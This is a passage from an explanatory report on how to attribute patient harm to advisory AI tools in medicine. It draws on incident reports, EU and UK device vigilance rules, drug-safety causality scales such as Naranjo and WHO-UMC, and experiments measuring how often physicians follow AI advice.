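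Unlike a trial, this method shows where a change would help. If training halved the effect of wrong estimates on physicians, it would also halve the deaths those estimates cause. But nobody observes the whole chain, and the numbers may come from studies of different patients. A treatment that saves people with large, obvious clots may do little for those with the small clots a tool tends to miss. The method also leaves out any effect the researchers did not think to include.

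### Which harms belong to the test

Even in a well-run trial, staff can find it hard to decide which harms to attribute to a test. Rick and colleagues, drawing on the experience of staff from ten trials, describe a randomized trial of an ultrasound technique for thyroid lumps. Patients in both groups had surgery, and nurses struggled to separate adverse events caused by the tests from those caused by treatment.

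If a patient has neck surgery only because of a misleading scan, and the operation damages a nerve, the damage is a complication of surgery, but the scan is also a cause under the but-for test. Examining the nerve can't reveal the scan's role. Comparing groups of patients who had different kinds of scan could show that one kind led to more operations and more damaged nerves, but not which patients could have avoided surgery.

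Another trial followed 1,200 mostly elderly people with kidney disease for three years. Its staff counted only adverse events within 24 hours of a test, since many participants would fall ill over three years for unrelated reasons. The rule makes sense for reactions to the contrast medium used in testing, but it would exclude most harm from a wrong result, because a patient who receives the wrong drug dose after a misleading kidney test may take weeks to become ill. A low count under this rule is evidence that the procedure is safe, but it provides little evidence about whether acting on the results is safe.

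### The Utrecht incident reports

Hospital incident reports in principle cover every stage of testing. Van Moll and colleagues screened 600 reports that staff at the University Medical Center Utrecht filed voluntarily in 2017 and 2018. Most were about diagnostic testing, and the researchers kept the 327 that concerned laboratory tests. In 77.1% of these, the error arose before the laboratory analysis, for example when someone ordered the wrong test or lost the sample. In 13.5% it arose during the analysis, and in 8.0% afterwards, when the laboratory reported the result or a clinician interpreted it. The researchers could not assign the remaining 1.5% to a stage.

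They found a potential diagnostic error in 195 cases, or 60%. About half of these were delays, and the rest were missed or wrong diagnoses. "Potential" is an important qualification, since 29 of the 195 had no negative consequence for the patient at all. Another 25 had major or disastrous consequences, which were much more common when the error arose late:

| When the error arose | Reports | Major or disastrous consequences |
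|---|---|---|
| Before the analysis | 252 | 10 (4%) |
| During the analysis | 44 | 8 (18%) |
| After the analysis | 26 | 7 (27%) |

The numbers are small, but van Moll and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. An early error often stops or delays the test, as when a sample goes missing and someone has to draw blood again. A wrong result takes longer to notice, and doctors may treat the patient based on it in the meantime. Software failures may follow the same pattern, since a physician can see that a risk tool has crashed but not that its estimate is wrong.

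The reports contain few errors by the people who used the results. In two cases a clinician didn't read a result, and in one a clinician misinterpreted it. Yet van Moll and colleagues cite earlier research on diagnostic errors outside hospital that led to malpractice claims, in which wrong interpretation of a test caused 37% of the errors. Part of the difference is probably due to who files the reports. Laboratory workers filed about a third of those in Utrecht, and they rarely see how a doctor interprets a result. A malpractice claim starts with an injured patient, and people then look back for the cause, so they are more likely to examine the doctor's decision.

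The researchers also did not try to establish what would have happened without each error. They classified the consequences from short free-text accounts, and for 30 reports they could not identify the consequences. The study is good evidence of where reported errors arise, but weaker evidence of how many injuries they caused.

### Indirect harm in European law

European law counts harm from a decision based on a test result as harm involving the test. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746* (2017), usually called the IVDR, covers in vitro diagnostics, or tests on specimens such as blood or tissue. Manufacturers must report certain incidents to a vigilance system, which authorities use to collect and assess reports of harm from products in use. Article 2(67) defines incidents to include malfunctions, inadequate instructions, and harm from a medical decision, action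 or failure to act based on a test's result. An incident is serious if it led, or might lead, "directly or indirectly" to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health.

For reporting purposes, an injury can be attributed to a test even when a doctor freely made the decision that led to it. Question 8 of the official guidance document MDCG 2023-3, reproduced in Casus Consulting's *MDCG 2023-3 Rev. 1 Q and A Vigilance Terms and Concepts* (2024), explains that the clause covers harm that a test does not cause "physically and directly" but that follows from a decision based on incorrect information. In its example, an inaccurate test leads a professional to make an incorrect decision, the patient receives inappropriate treatment, and the patient's health seriously deteriorates. The professional's mistake is part of the incident and does not excuse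 the manufacturer from reporting it. Kemp's *Updated MDCG 2023-3 Q&A on vigilance terms and concepts* lists the changes in the current version, revision 2 of January 2025, which are editorial and do not affect question 8.

The guidance is narrower than the regulation in one respect. Article 2(67) refers to decisions based on a test's information or results, whether right or wrong, while question 8 of the guidance refers only to incorrect information or results. If a doctor misreads a correct result, the event may therefore fall outside question 8, but it could still be an incident if confusing instructions or a poor display led to the mistake.

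Software that works from medical records or vital signs, rather than specimens, generally comes under a separate EU regulation on medical devices. The guidance also recognizes indirect harm from those products. Its example is a faulty blood-pressure monitor whose readings lead someone to give the wrong dose of a drug.

HALMED's *Adverse incidents*, guidance from the Croatian regulator, requires manufacturers to report a serious incident when a causal link to the device is established, reasonably possible or suspected. The factors to consider include medical plausibility, the opinions of healthcare professionals and earlier similar incidents. The threshold has to be low because manufacturers have only 10 days to report a death.

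### Errors that the manufacturer expects

No test is perfect, so manufacturers would have to file reports constantly if every false result counted as a new failure. Question 9 of the guidance covers "expected erroneous results", which are errors the manufacturer has documented and quantified in advance, at a rate that is acceptable given the benefits to patients. The manufacturer includes these in trend reporting, which looks for increases in frequency or severity. An error outside the declared performance is treated like any other incident and needs an individual report if it is serious. If the manufacturer can't show before the deadline that a potentially serious incident was an expected error, it must report the incident as serious.

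This rule could give an uncomfortable result for the chest-pain tool. Suppose the developer declared that 2% of the patients the tool clears would have a clot. The woman's low estimate might then be an expected error, and her death would only add one to a count, even if the estimate caused it.

Trends are also limited as evidence about individuals. Suppose 35 of 1,000 cleared patients turn out to have clots, when the developer declared 20. Chance is a poor explanation for an excess this large, so something has probably gone wrong with the tool or how people use it. But nobody can say which 15 patients are the extra ones. If the baseline is a tool that performs as declared, the probability that it would have caught a particular missed clot is 15/35, or 0.43, assuming it would also have caught every clot that the actual tool caught.

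The British definition of an incident covers more events than the European one. The UK Government's *Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* include an erroneous result from a diagnostic device "which informs a decision in relation to medical treatment". Taylor Wessing's *Updated post-market surveillance rules for medical devices in the UK* (2023), commenting on a draft, points out that this definition does not require the decision to cause harm and makes no allowance for errors within the permitted tolerance.

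Not all of those events need an individual report. Under the UK regulator's guidance, the MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements*, an incident is serious only if it led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in health. The MHRA also lists a significant increase in expected false results as an example of a reportable trend. But a single death after an expected error may need its own report in Great Britain, whereas in the EU it could count only towards a trend.

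The British guidance is also more explicit about software. The NHS's *Identifying adverse incidents for Software as a Medical Device*, a digest for developers, describes indirect harm as the most likely outcome when medical software goes wrong. In one example, a melanoma detection app gives an inaccurate result, and the user decides not to see an expert. In another, a user enters the wrong value into a contraception app, relies on its output and becomes pregnant, so an incident can begin with the user's own error.

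The MHRA's examples of incidents to report under the vigilance system include an AI tool for identifying normal x-rays that misses an abnormality and so delays a diagnosis. They also include a false result from a home HIV test that indirectly causes serious harm. The manufacturer must report the false HIV result even if other tests or medical opinions would contribute to the final diagnosis. By this reasoning, the fact that a doctor could have caught an error doesn't excuse the manufacturer from reporting it.

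The European rules may change. The Commission proposed amending both device regulations in December 2025, and the Council was still examining the proposal in June 2026, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* (2026).

### Where AI advice differs from a test

An error can be called expected only if the error rate is known. A manufacturer can measure how often a blood test, or software that answers yes or no, misses a disease. Either rate may change at a new hospital, where patients and record-keeping differ, though this is probably more of a problem for software that relies on clinicians' notes and orders. For a tool that writes free text, it is unclear what to count as an error, because advice can be partly right, or right but misleadingly worded.

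The second apparent difference, that a test reports a measurement while AI offers an interpretation, holds only for some tests. Rakha, Shaaban and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contextual diagnostic framework for evaluating histopathology grey zones* that pathologists must often divide a continuum into categories. Competent experts can disagree about whether a breast sample shows abnormal cells or an early form of cancer. Rakha and colleagues therefore want reviewers to ask whether a diagnosis was reasonable given the information available at the time before they consider whether it caused harm. Investigators of AI advice need a similar first step, because a low estimate for a patient with a clot can mislead her physician and still be the best estimate anyone could have made from her data.

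The analogy is weakest when software proposes the action itself. A doctor who sees a lipase value of 858 still has to decide what disease it indicates and what to do about it. A recommendation to give insulin combines those steps, so the doctor has fewer chances to notice a mistake. The recommendation can also be wrong even when all the data are right, for instance if the patient has good reasons to avoid the drug. To calculate an error rate, researchers would first have to decide the best action for each patient, and doctors may disagree about it.

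Repeating the baby's lipase test exposed the error because the true value had not changed. Repeating a question to an AI system may not expose bad advice. Some systems can give different answers to the same question, so if a hospital asks a chatbot again and gets good advice, the first answer may still have been bad. Software that always gives the same output for the same input will reproduce any flaw. Repeating the question therefore can't replace a record of what the physician saw.

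Finally, a laboratory test usually gives the doctor new information, whereas an AI tool may use only what is already in the patient's chart. In that case, the tool and the physician are likely to make errors on the same patients, such as those whose records omit an earlier clot. This undermines the simple multiplication in the linked-evidence method. The figure of six deaths depends on the assumption that physicians without the tool would miss 20% of clots in every group of patients. If they would instead miss 40% of the clots that the tool gets wrong, wrong estimates raise the miss rate in that group by only 10 percentage points, from 40% to 50%, and cause two deaths per 1,000 patients with clots.

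If physicians still miss 20% of clots overall, they must do slightly better on the patients for whom the tool's estimate is correct. Correct estimates then prevent 23 deaths instead of 27. The net benefit is 21 deaths prevented in both versions, so researchers who only compared death rates in a trial could not distinguish a tool that kills six patients from one that kills two. They would also have to record what physicians intended to do before seeing the estimate.

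## Scoring single cases with scales from drug safety

Drug regulators and manufacturers judge single cases of suspected harm every day. Someone falls ill after taking a medicine, a doctor or relative sends in a report, and an assessor decides how likely it is that the medicine caused the illness. Specialists call this causality assessment. The US regulator's database received more than two million such reports in 2025 (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*). Investigators of advisory AI might hope to borrow the method, and researchers have studied how well it works for decades.

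Pradhan, Lavallée and colleagues (2023), in *Causality assessment of adverse drug reaction*, found 21 tools for judging whether a drug caused a reaction, none universally accepted. Most assessors use clinical judgement, either alone or with a standard tool such as the Naranjo scale or the WHO-UMC system, according to Ohta, Ota and Ohta (2026) in *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*.

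### The Naranjo scale

Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981), in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, reduced the judgement to ten questions. The assessor answers each with yes, no or "do not know", and adds up the points. "Do not know" always scores zero. The other points are as follows, according to LiverTox, a US government reference work on liver injury from drugs:

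| Question (in shortened form) | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do conclusive earlier reports describe this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| 3. Did it ease after the patient stopped the drug or took a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| 5. Could something else have caused it alone? | −1 | +2 |
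| 6. Did it return on a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic concentration of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 |
| 8. Did it get worse on a higher dose or milder on a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

Totals run from −4 to +13. The drug counts as a definite cause at 9 or more, a probable cause at 5 to 8, a possible cause at 1 to 4 and a doubtful cause at 0 or less. If the patient was taking several drugs, the assessor scores each separately and treats the one with the highest score as the most likely cause.

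Question 3 concerns dechallenge, or withdrawing the suspected drug to see whether the event stops. Question 4 concerns rechallenge, or giving the drug again to see whether the event returns. Together they nearly carry out the but-for test on a real person. If a rash fades when a patient stops an antibiotic and returns when she restarts it, few other explanations remain.

Rechallenge is rare, partly because doctors are reluctant to repeat a dangerous reaction. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of a positive rechallenge in only 0.4% of about 1.5 million American reports from 2024. Without a rechallenge, a placebo, a blood level or a change of dose, a case can score at most 8 points, one short of "definite".

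### Categories, expert judgement and probabilities

The WHO-UMC system is named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which analyses drug reports from many countries. The assessor reads the report and, without scoring points, chooses one of six categories: certain, probable, possible, unlikely, conditional or unassessable. According to the centre's *Clinical assessment* (2024), the system is a practical tool for single reports. For a series of reports about the same event, the centre uses the Bradford Hill criteria, which include the strength and consistency of an association.

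Medsafe, New Zealand's medicines regulator, publishes similar definitions in *Adverse Reaction Reporting* (2013). A link is certain only if the event's timing is plausible, no other disease or medicine explains it, it improved after the medicine was stopped, and it returned when the medicine was given again, where such a rechallenge was appropriate. The event must also be a recognisable effect of the medicine or a clearly identifiable clinical event. For a probable link, the timing must fit, another cause must be unlikely, and the patient must have improved after the medicine was stopped.

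In the WHO-UMC system, "possible" means that the timing fits but a disease or another drug could also explain the event. "Unlikely" means that the timing makes a link improbable and other explanations are plausible. "Conditional" is a temporary label for a case that needs more information, and "unassessable" is for reports that are too incomplete or contradictory to judge.

For advisory AI, it matters a good deal that a case must meet every criterion of a WHO-UMC category, whereas on the Naranjo scale a strong answer to one question can make up for a weak answer to another.

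*Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) classes the WHO-UMC system as a form of "global introspection", in which an expert weighs everything in the report and gives a verdict. It quotes a critic who called this approach "neither reproducible, valid, nor accountable". The alternatives are algorithms, such as the Naranjo scale, and Bayesian methods.

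A Bayesian assessor starts with the odds that the drug was the cause before looking at the details of the case, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each finding:

new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding if the drug was the cause, divided by its probability if the drug was not. Suppose a drug causes one in three liver injuries among the people who take it, so the starting odds are 1 to 2. If onset within a week is four times as probable when the drug is the cause, the odds for a patient with such an onset become 4 to 2, a probability of two-thirds. Realistic numbers are hard to find, but the method can work in practice. Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* that an expert-defined Bayesian network cut the time per assessment from days to hours at a Portuguese drug-safety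 centre.

### How far assessors agree

If two assessors often give the same case different scores, the score depends partly on who happened to assess it. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

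Naranjo and colleagues asked two physicians and four pharmacists to judge 63 suspected reactions from medical journals. When the assessors had only the conventional definitions of categories such as "definite" and "probable", each pair agreed on the category in 41% to 57% of cases (kappa 0.21 to 0.37). Six weeks later, using the ten questions, they agreed in 83% to 92% of cases.

Later results were mostly less impressive. *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* (Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues, 2011) tested the Naranjo scale on children's hospital admissions and compared it with the team's own flowchart, the Liverpool tool. Mouton and colleagues compared the Liverpool tool with the WHO-UMC system in South Africa. LiverTox summarises a Spanish study that compared the Naranjo scale with RUCAM, a scale designed for liver injury.

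| Study | Assessors and cases | Method | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naranjo and colleagues | 6 assessors, 63 cases | Naranjo | 0.69–0.86 |
| Gallagher and colleagues | 7 assessors, 40 cases | Naranjo | 0.45 |
| | | Liverpool | 0.48 |
| Gallagher and colleagues | 7 assessors, 40 further cases | Naranjo | 0.44 |
| | | Liverpool | 0.60 |
| Mouton and colleagues | 4 assessors, 48 cases | WHO-UMC | 0.61 |
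| | | Liverpool | 0.27 |
| Spanish study in LiverTox | 2 assessors, 225 cases | Naranjo | 0.17 |
| | | RUCAM | 0.71 |

These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the studies calculated kappa in different ways and some cases were harder than others. But the best results for the Naranjo scale and the Liverpool tool came from their developers, who, unlike outsiders, don't have to guess what each question is supposed to mean.

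Training may explain much of the difference. Before their main study, Ha and colleagues had three experts apply the WHO-UMC criteria to a few practice cases, and agreement fell short of their target kappa of 0.5. The experts discussed their differences and tried again on new cases. Kappa rose to 0.64, and then to 0.76 in the main study. So a group can learn to agree, though another group might learn to apply the criteria differently.

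The choice of scale also changes the verdict. In Gallagher and colleagues' first 40 cases, the same seven assessors gave 280 ratings with each tool. They rated the drug a definite cause 8 times with the Naranjo scale and 125 times with the Liverpool tool. Some reactions that the assessors had unanimously considered definite, such as repeated fevers with low white-cell counts during chemotherapy, did not score enough points on the Naranjo scale to be rated definite. *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017) compared ten algorithms on 44 hospital cases and also reports that results vary with the algorithm. A rating of "probable" on one of these scales is therefore neither a measured probability nor a finding that the drug was more likely than not the cause.

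Whether someone could have avoided the reaction is a separate question, closer to the question of fault, and assessors also find it hard to judge. In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, agreement among six reviewers of 50 cases reached a kappa of only 0.31.

### No gold standard

Agreement matters more because nobody can check the answers by observing what would have happened to the patient without the drug. Naranjo and colleagues acknowledged that their assessors could all agree and still be wrong. They compared the assessors' ratings with the consensus of three experts, all of whom had co-written the paper.

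A larger Japanese study, *Improving the assessment of adverse drug reactions using the Naranjo Algorithm* (Murayama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2018), gives the scale some support. It covered 1,579 suspected reactions among hospital patients, of which physicians judged 997 (63%) to be real. Among cases that scored at least 5 points, physicians judged 94% to be real. The scale evidently captures much of what physicians look for. But the study again used physicians' judgement as the standard, so any errors that physicians commonly make would count as correct answers.

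Assessors in the original study disagreed most on question 5, about alternative causes. Gallagher and colleagues also criticised the question's wording, because an assessor can rarely rule out every other cause. They added that nobody had justified the scale's weights or cut-offs.

Recent work with language models shows which parts of the scoring are reproducible. Heckmann and colleagues had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, apply the Naranjo scale to American reports that experts had also scored. The model's overall category matched the experts' in 45% of cases. One reason was missing treatment dates. The experts gave no points for timing in 99% of the reports, but the model often inferred the timing from context and gave two points. Adjusting the randomness of the model's answers case by case raised the match to 72% in a sample of 100 reports. But the adjustment used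 the experts' answers as its target, so it does not show how well the model would do on new reports.

On question 5, the model agreed with the experts on 74% of the 723 reports, but kappa was only 0.18 because they would have agreed on about 68% by chance. On questions 7 to 9, agreement was perfect because the reports contained no blood levels, dose changes or earlier reactions, so the model and the experts scored every case zero.

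Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026), in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, divided the work among four AI agents. The final categories matched the experts' for 79% of 1,562 drug-event pairs, with a kappa of 0.59. The junior assessor who turned the agents' reasoning into scores had apparently also drafted the experts' scores, which may have raised the agreement. Agreement was again weakest on question 5, at 0.27, and five of the ten questions scored zero for every pair.

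Ha and colleagues measured models' consistency separately from their agreement with experts. They ran several models five times on each of 337 drug-event pairs, using the WHO-UMC categories. Kappa was 0.73 to 0.92 between repeated runs, but only 0.37 to 0.64 between the models and the experts. Models can therefore make scoring more repeatable without making it more accurate. Even the best model did badly on "possible", the category for cases with a competing explanation.

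Perfect agreement between humans isn't always reassuring either. In *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026), two human assessors agreed on every question in all 150 reports. Trained assessors often disagree elsewhere, so this agreement probably reflects sparse reports or a shared way of reading them.

### From drugs to algorithms

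In 2021, Embi proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" for applying the methods of drug-safety monitoring to algorithms in healthcare. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea and includes causality assessment among the practices to copy. One of its reasons is that an assessment can rule out a suspected cause. A hospital that blames its software for every bad outcome may switch off a useful tool and leave the real cause in place.

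They compare rechallenge to a reproducibility test, in which investigators run the system again to find the exact conditions under which the error occurs. They compare checking which other drugs the patient was taking to an ablation study, in which investigators remove or replace one component at a time to find the one responsible.

Both work well inside the software. Suppose nobody had recorded the woman's earlier blood clot when the chest-pain tool gave its low estimate. Investigators can add the missing entry and run the tool again. If the estimate is now high, the omission was a but-for cause of the low estimate, and the evidence for this is clearer than most drug assessors ever get.

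Balendran and colleagues include human interpretation among the components to test by ablation. But investigators can't replace a physician's reasoning and leave everything else unchanged, as they can with a data feed.

These parallels do not amount to a scale, because Balendran and colleagues offer no scored questions or cut-offs. The 2026 studies above use AI to assess drugs and do not apply drug scales to AI. None of the drug scales described here has been validated for advisory AI. A score for an AI case is therefore only a way of organising the evidence, and the word "probable" shouldn't carry extra authority because it came from a scale.

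### The ten questions applied to the chest-pain case

Trying the scale on the woman with chest pain is still useful because it shows what evidence is missing. Suppose investigators have only the records. The developer's instructions warn that false low estimates can lead to missed clots. The physician opened the low estimate before the woman went home without a scan, and an autopsy found that a clot killed her.

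| Question for advisory AI | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do reliable sources show that such outputs can lead to such harm? | Yes, the developer's instructions | +1 |
| 2. Did the harm follow the output? | Yes | +2 |
| 3. Did the harm ease after someone withdrew or corrected the output? | Not applicable, since she died | 0 |
| 4. Did the harm return when the output appeared again? | Nobody can test this | 0 |
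| 5. Could something else alone explain the missed clot? | Yes, physicians also miss clots unaided | −1 |
| 6. Did the same harm follow a blank or dummy output? | No data | 0 |
| 7. Was there a toxic concentration? | No counterpart | 0 |
| 8. Was the harm worse after a more emphatic output? | There was only one output | 0 |
| 9. Had similar outputs misled this physician before? | Unknown | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the harm? | Yes, the autopsy | +1 |

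The total is 3, or "possible". The same records give 3 points in all four histories that fit the case, although the estimate caused her death in only one of them, so the score can't distinguish that history from the others.

The total also depends heavily on how the assessor reads question 5. If the question is about her death, the answer is always yes, because the clot was enough to kill her, and the same would be true of almost any patient who dies of an untreated disease. If the question is about the missed clot, as in the table, an investigator might rule out other explanations after interviewing the physician. That would change the answer to no and raise the total from 3 to 6, or "probable".

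Under LiverTox's instructions, an assessor may also answer yes to question 4 without a rechallenge if the causal link is well known and a rechallenge would be impossible for clinical or ethical reasons. Here, this exception adds 2 points and counts the same general knowledge twice, since question 1 already gives a point for it. The chest-pain case can score anything from 3 to 8, depending on how the assessor answers questions 4 and 5.

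Without the exception, a single output that leads to a death can score at most 7, because the other 6 points depend on withdrawal, repetition, a placebo, a concentration or a change of dose. Medsafe's definitions are stricter, because both "certain" and "probable" require improvement on withdrawal. A fatal case could therefore be rated "possible" at best, however strong the other evidence.

The Liverpool tool handles one-off exposures better. If a patient received a medicine only once, such as a vaccine, the assessor can mark withdrawal as unassessable and follow the same path as for a yes. A single risk estimate is more like a vaccine than a daily pill. But the assessors in Mouton and colleagues' study were unsure how to use the tool's flowchart when the patient had died.

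### Where the analogy fails

A drug often leaves a measurable amount in the blood, and a larger amount usually has a larger effect. An AI output has no comparable dose. A display log can record that the estimate was on the screen, but not how much it influenced the physician. The size of the error is a poor substitute for dose, because an estimate that is only slightly too low can still fall below the threshold for a scan and cause as much harm as a larger error.

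Withdrawing a treatment tests whether it harmed the patient, not whether the AI's advice led the doctor to prescribe it. Suppose a system wrongly recommends insulin, the doctor prescribes it, and the patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low. The patient recovers when the insulin stops. Nobody doubted that insulin lowers blood sugar, and this successful dechallenge doesn't show whether the doctor would have prescribed it without the recommendation.

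A hospital could switch the tool off for several months, count the missed clots, and switch it on again. This would be a kind of dechallenge and rechallenge for the whole department. It could be good evidence that the tool causes misses in general, but not that it caused this particular miss.

Rerunning the software on the original inputs, or replay, can show whether it would produce the same estimate. The physician's decision can't be repeated under the original conditions, because the physician now knows that the patient died. Investigators could show the case to physicians who have never heard of it, giving the estimate to only half of them. This would indicate how often the estimate changes such a decision, but the result might not apply to the woman's own physician, who might have been unusually cautious or trusting.

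Drug scales fit advisory AI poorly because they are designed for cases in which the same patient takes the drug and has the reaction. With advisory AI, the physician is exposed to the output and the patient suffers the harm. Question 9 therefore had to change from the patient's earlier reactions to the physician's. None of the ten questions covers what happened between the physician and the patient.

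Pradhan and colleagues cite a 2018 tool by Zorzela and colleagues for both "direct and indirect adverse events" of treatments, so the idea of assessing indirect harm already exists in medicine. A tool for advisory AI would still need a question about the decision-maker.

### A question about the changed decision

An added item could cover whether the decision-maker saw the output before deciding, and whether they would have decided differently under the baseline. The assessor would have to state which baseline they used.

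Good evidence for "yes" would be a record made before anyone knew the outcome, such as a log showing that the physician ordered a scan, opened the low estimate, and cancelled the order a minute later. The answer would be "no" if the notes showed that the physician had settled on a decision before opening the tool, or if the physician acted against the advice. If the only evidence is what the physician remembers after the death, the answer should usually be "do not know".

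This item should not simply be added to the total. If the physician never opened the tool, its output can't have changed the decision, but the case would still get points for earlier reports, timing and the autopsy. On an additive scale, those points could outweigh a no on this item, even though that no rules out causation. A no should therefore end the assessment, unless the output could have reached the patient's care by another route, such as a colleague. The Liverpool flowchart and the WHO-UMC categories are better models for this than the Naranjo total.

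Showing that the estimate changed the decision is not enough to show that it caused the harm. If the woman was already beyond saving, the estimate changed the decision but did not cause her death. The assessor would also have to ask whether the decision made without the estimate would have prevented the harm. Drug safety scales don't need this question because no human decision comes between the drug and the harm.

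Giving a yes 2 points would be as arbitrary as the original weights. A Bayesian calculation also needs a guess, but it makes the guess explicit. At the invented rates used earlier, with no advice as the baseline, the probability that the wrong estimate caused the missed clot was 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If a cancelled scan order is four times as likely when the estimate caused the miss as when it didn't, finding one raises the odds to 6 to 1, a probability of about 0.86. If the cancelled order is also irrelevant to whether treatment would have worked, the probability that the estimate caused her death rises from 0.48 to about 0.69. The factor of four is invented too, but researchers could estimate it by studying real decisions.

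They could also partly test the new item against known answers, which drug assessors have never been able to do. If physicians record a provisional decision before seeing the output and a final one afterwards, any change is recorded. Assessors could then judge the same cases from the ordinary records, without seeing the provisional decisions, and researchers could count how often the assessors were right. The test would be imperfect, because writing down a decision first might make physicians less willing to change it, but it would still be a firmer standard than the consensus of three experts.

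## Measuring how often advice changes decisions

The chest-pain calculations used invented rates for how often physicians miss a clot. To get real rates, researchers have to compare the decisions people make under different advice. Most such experiments test for automation bias, the tendency to favor automated advice, or the absence of an automated warning, over other available evidence.

Researchers can ask the same person to decide before and after seeing the advice, show or withhold the advice at random, or plant wrong advice and count how many people follow it. These designs have different biases and baselines, so their results can look contradictory when they are not.

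### The same person, before and after

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease. Each physician answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites medical sources, and could revise their own answer. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

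The simplest measure of influence is the switch rate, the share of decisions that change after advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study it was at least 18%, but that figure mixes corrected errors with new ones, so they also report two narrower rates. When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician adopted CORA's answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%) and abandoned it in the other 17 (35%).

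Citations seemed to strongly affect whether physicians changed their answers. Physicians who thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. But the researchers did not randomly assign whether physicians saw support, and those already persuaded by the answer may have read the citations more generously.

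In this design, the first answer records what each physician thought without advice, but a second look can change an answer by itself. The published counts imply that 6 of the 23 spoiled answers came after CORA had given the right answer, so those physicians weren't following wrong advice. The design can also undercount the effect of advice if people are reluctant to abandon a recorded answer.

A tool often shows its output before the physician has formed a view. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both uses improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but an average improvement does not show whether wrong advice is more persuasive when it comes first.

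### Advice shown or withheld at random

Randomly assigning advice removes the effect of taking a second look at a case. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients in difficult written cases. Each physician saw AI advice in all but one case, chosen at random.

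Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose it in 26.8% of cases, while physicians without advice chose the same treatment in 8.0%. An investigator who ignored the 8.0% baseline would attribute every matching decision to the AI, when about three in ten of them would have happened anyway.

Counting how often decisions match the AI's advice can also miss some of its influence. The recommendations were often poor in these cases. Physicians who always followed them would have chosen a treatment that experts rated optimal only 31.8% of the time, but the physicians actually did so 56.3% of the time. When the advice was poor, they picked a plan close to the recommended one, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without advice, though this difference could be chance. A simple switch rate would count these physicians as having rejected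 the advice, even if it had influenced them.

Another group saw only the AI's advice on which treatments to avoid. When the AI wrongly warned against a good treatment, the share of physicians who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. This resembles the chest-pain case, in which the harm came from something the physician did not do.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often doctors' diagnoses match an AI's by coincidence. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI assistant listened to all of them but displayed its suggestions in only about half. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) where the doctor could see the suggestion, and in 19 of 47 (40.4%)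 where the doctor could not.

Most of the apparent deference was therefore probably shared error. The doctor and the software worked from the same conversation, so a misleading history could lead both to the wrong diagnosis. The remaining gap of 16.5 percentage points could be due to chance (P = .09). An employee of the assistant's manufacturer co-wrote the paper, but the assessors judged the diagnoses without knowing which doctors had seen the suggestions.

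Random assignment gives rates only for groups, and if the same people see advice in some cases but not others, their decisions without it may not represent unaided judgement. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports on a tool that checks clinicians' work during visits. Among clinicians with access to its alerts, the share of visits whose first check gave a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while it stayed at 45–50% among those without access. The clinicians with access had apparently learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool flagged them, and switching it off for one patient would not undo that learning.

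### Planted errors

Good tools are seldom wrong, so planting errors is faster than waiting for natural ones, which may take a long time to appear. The best-known early results came from studies with planted errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

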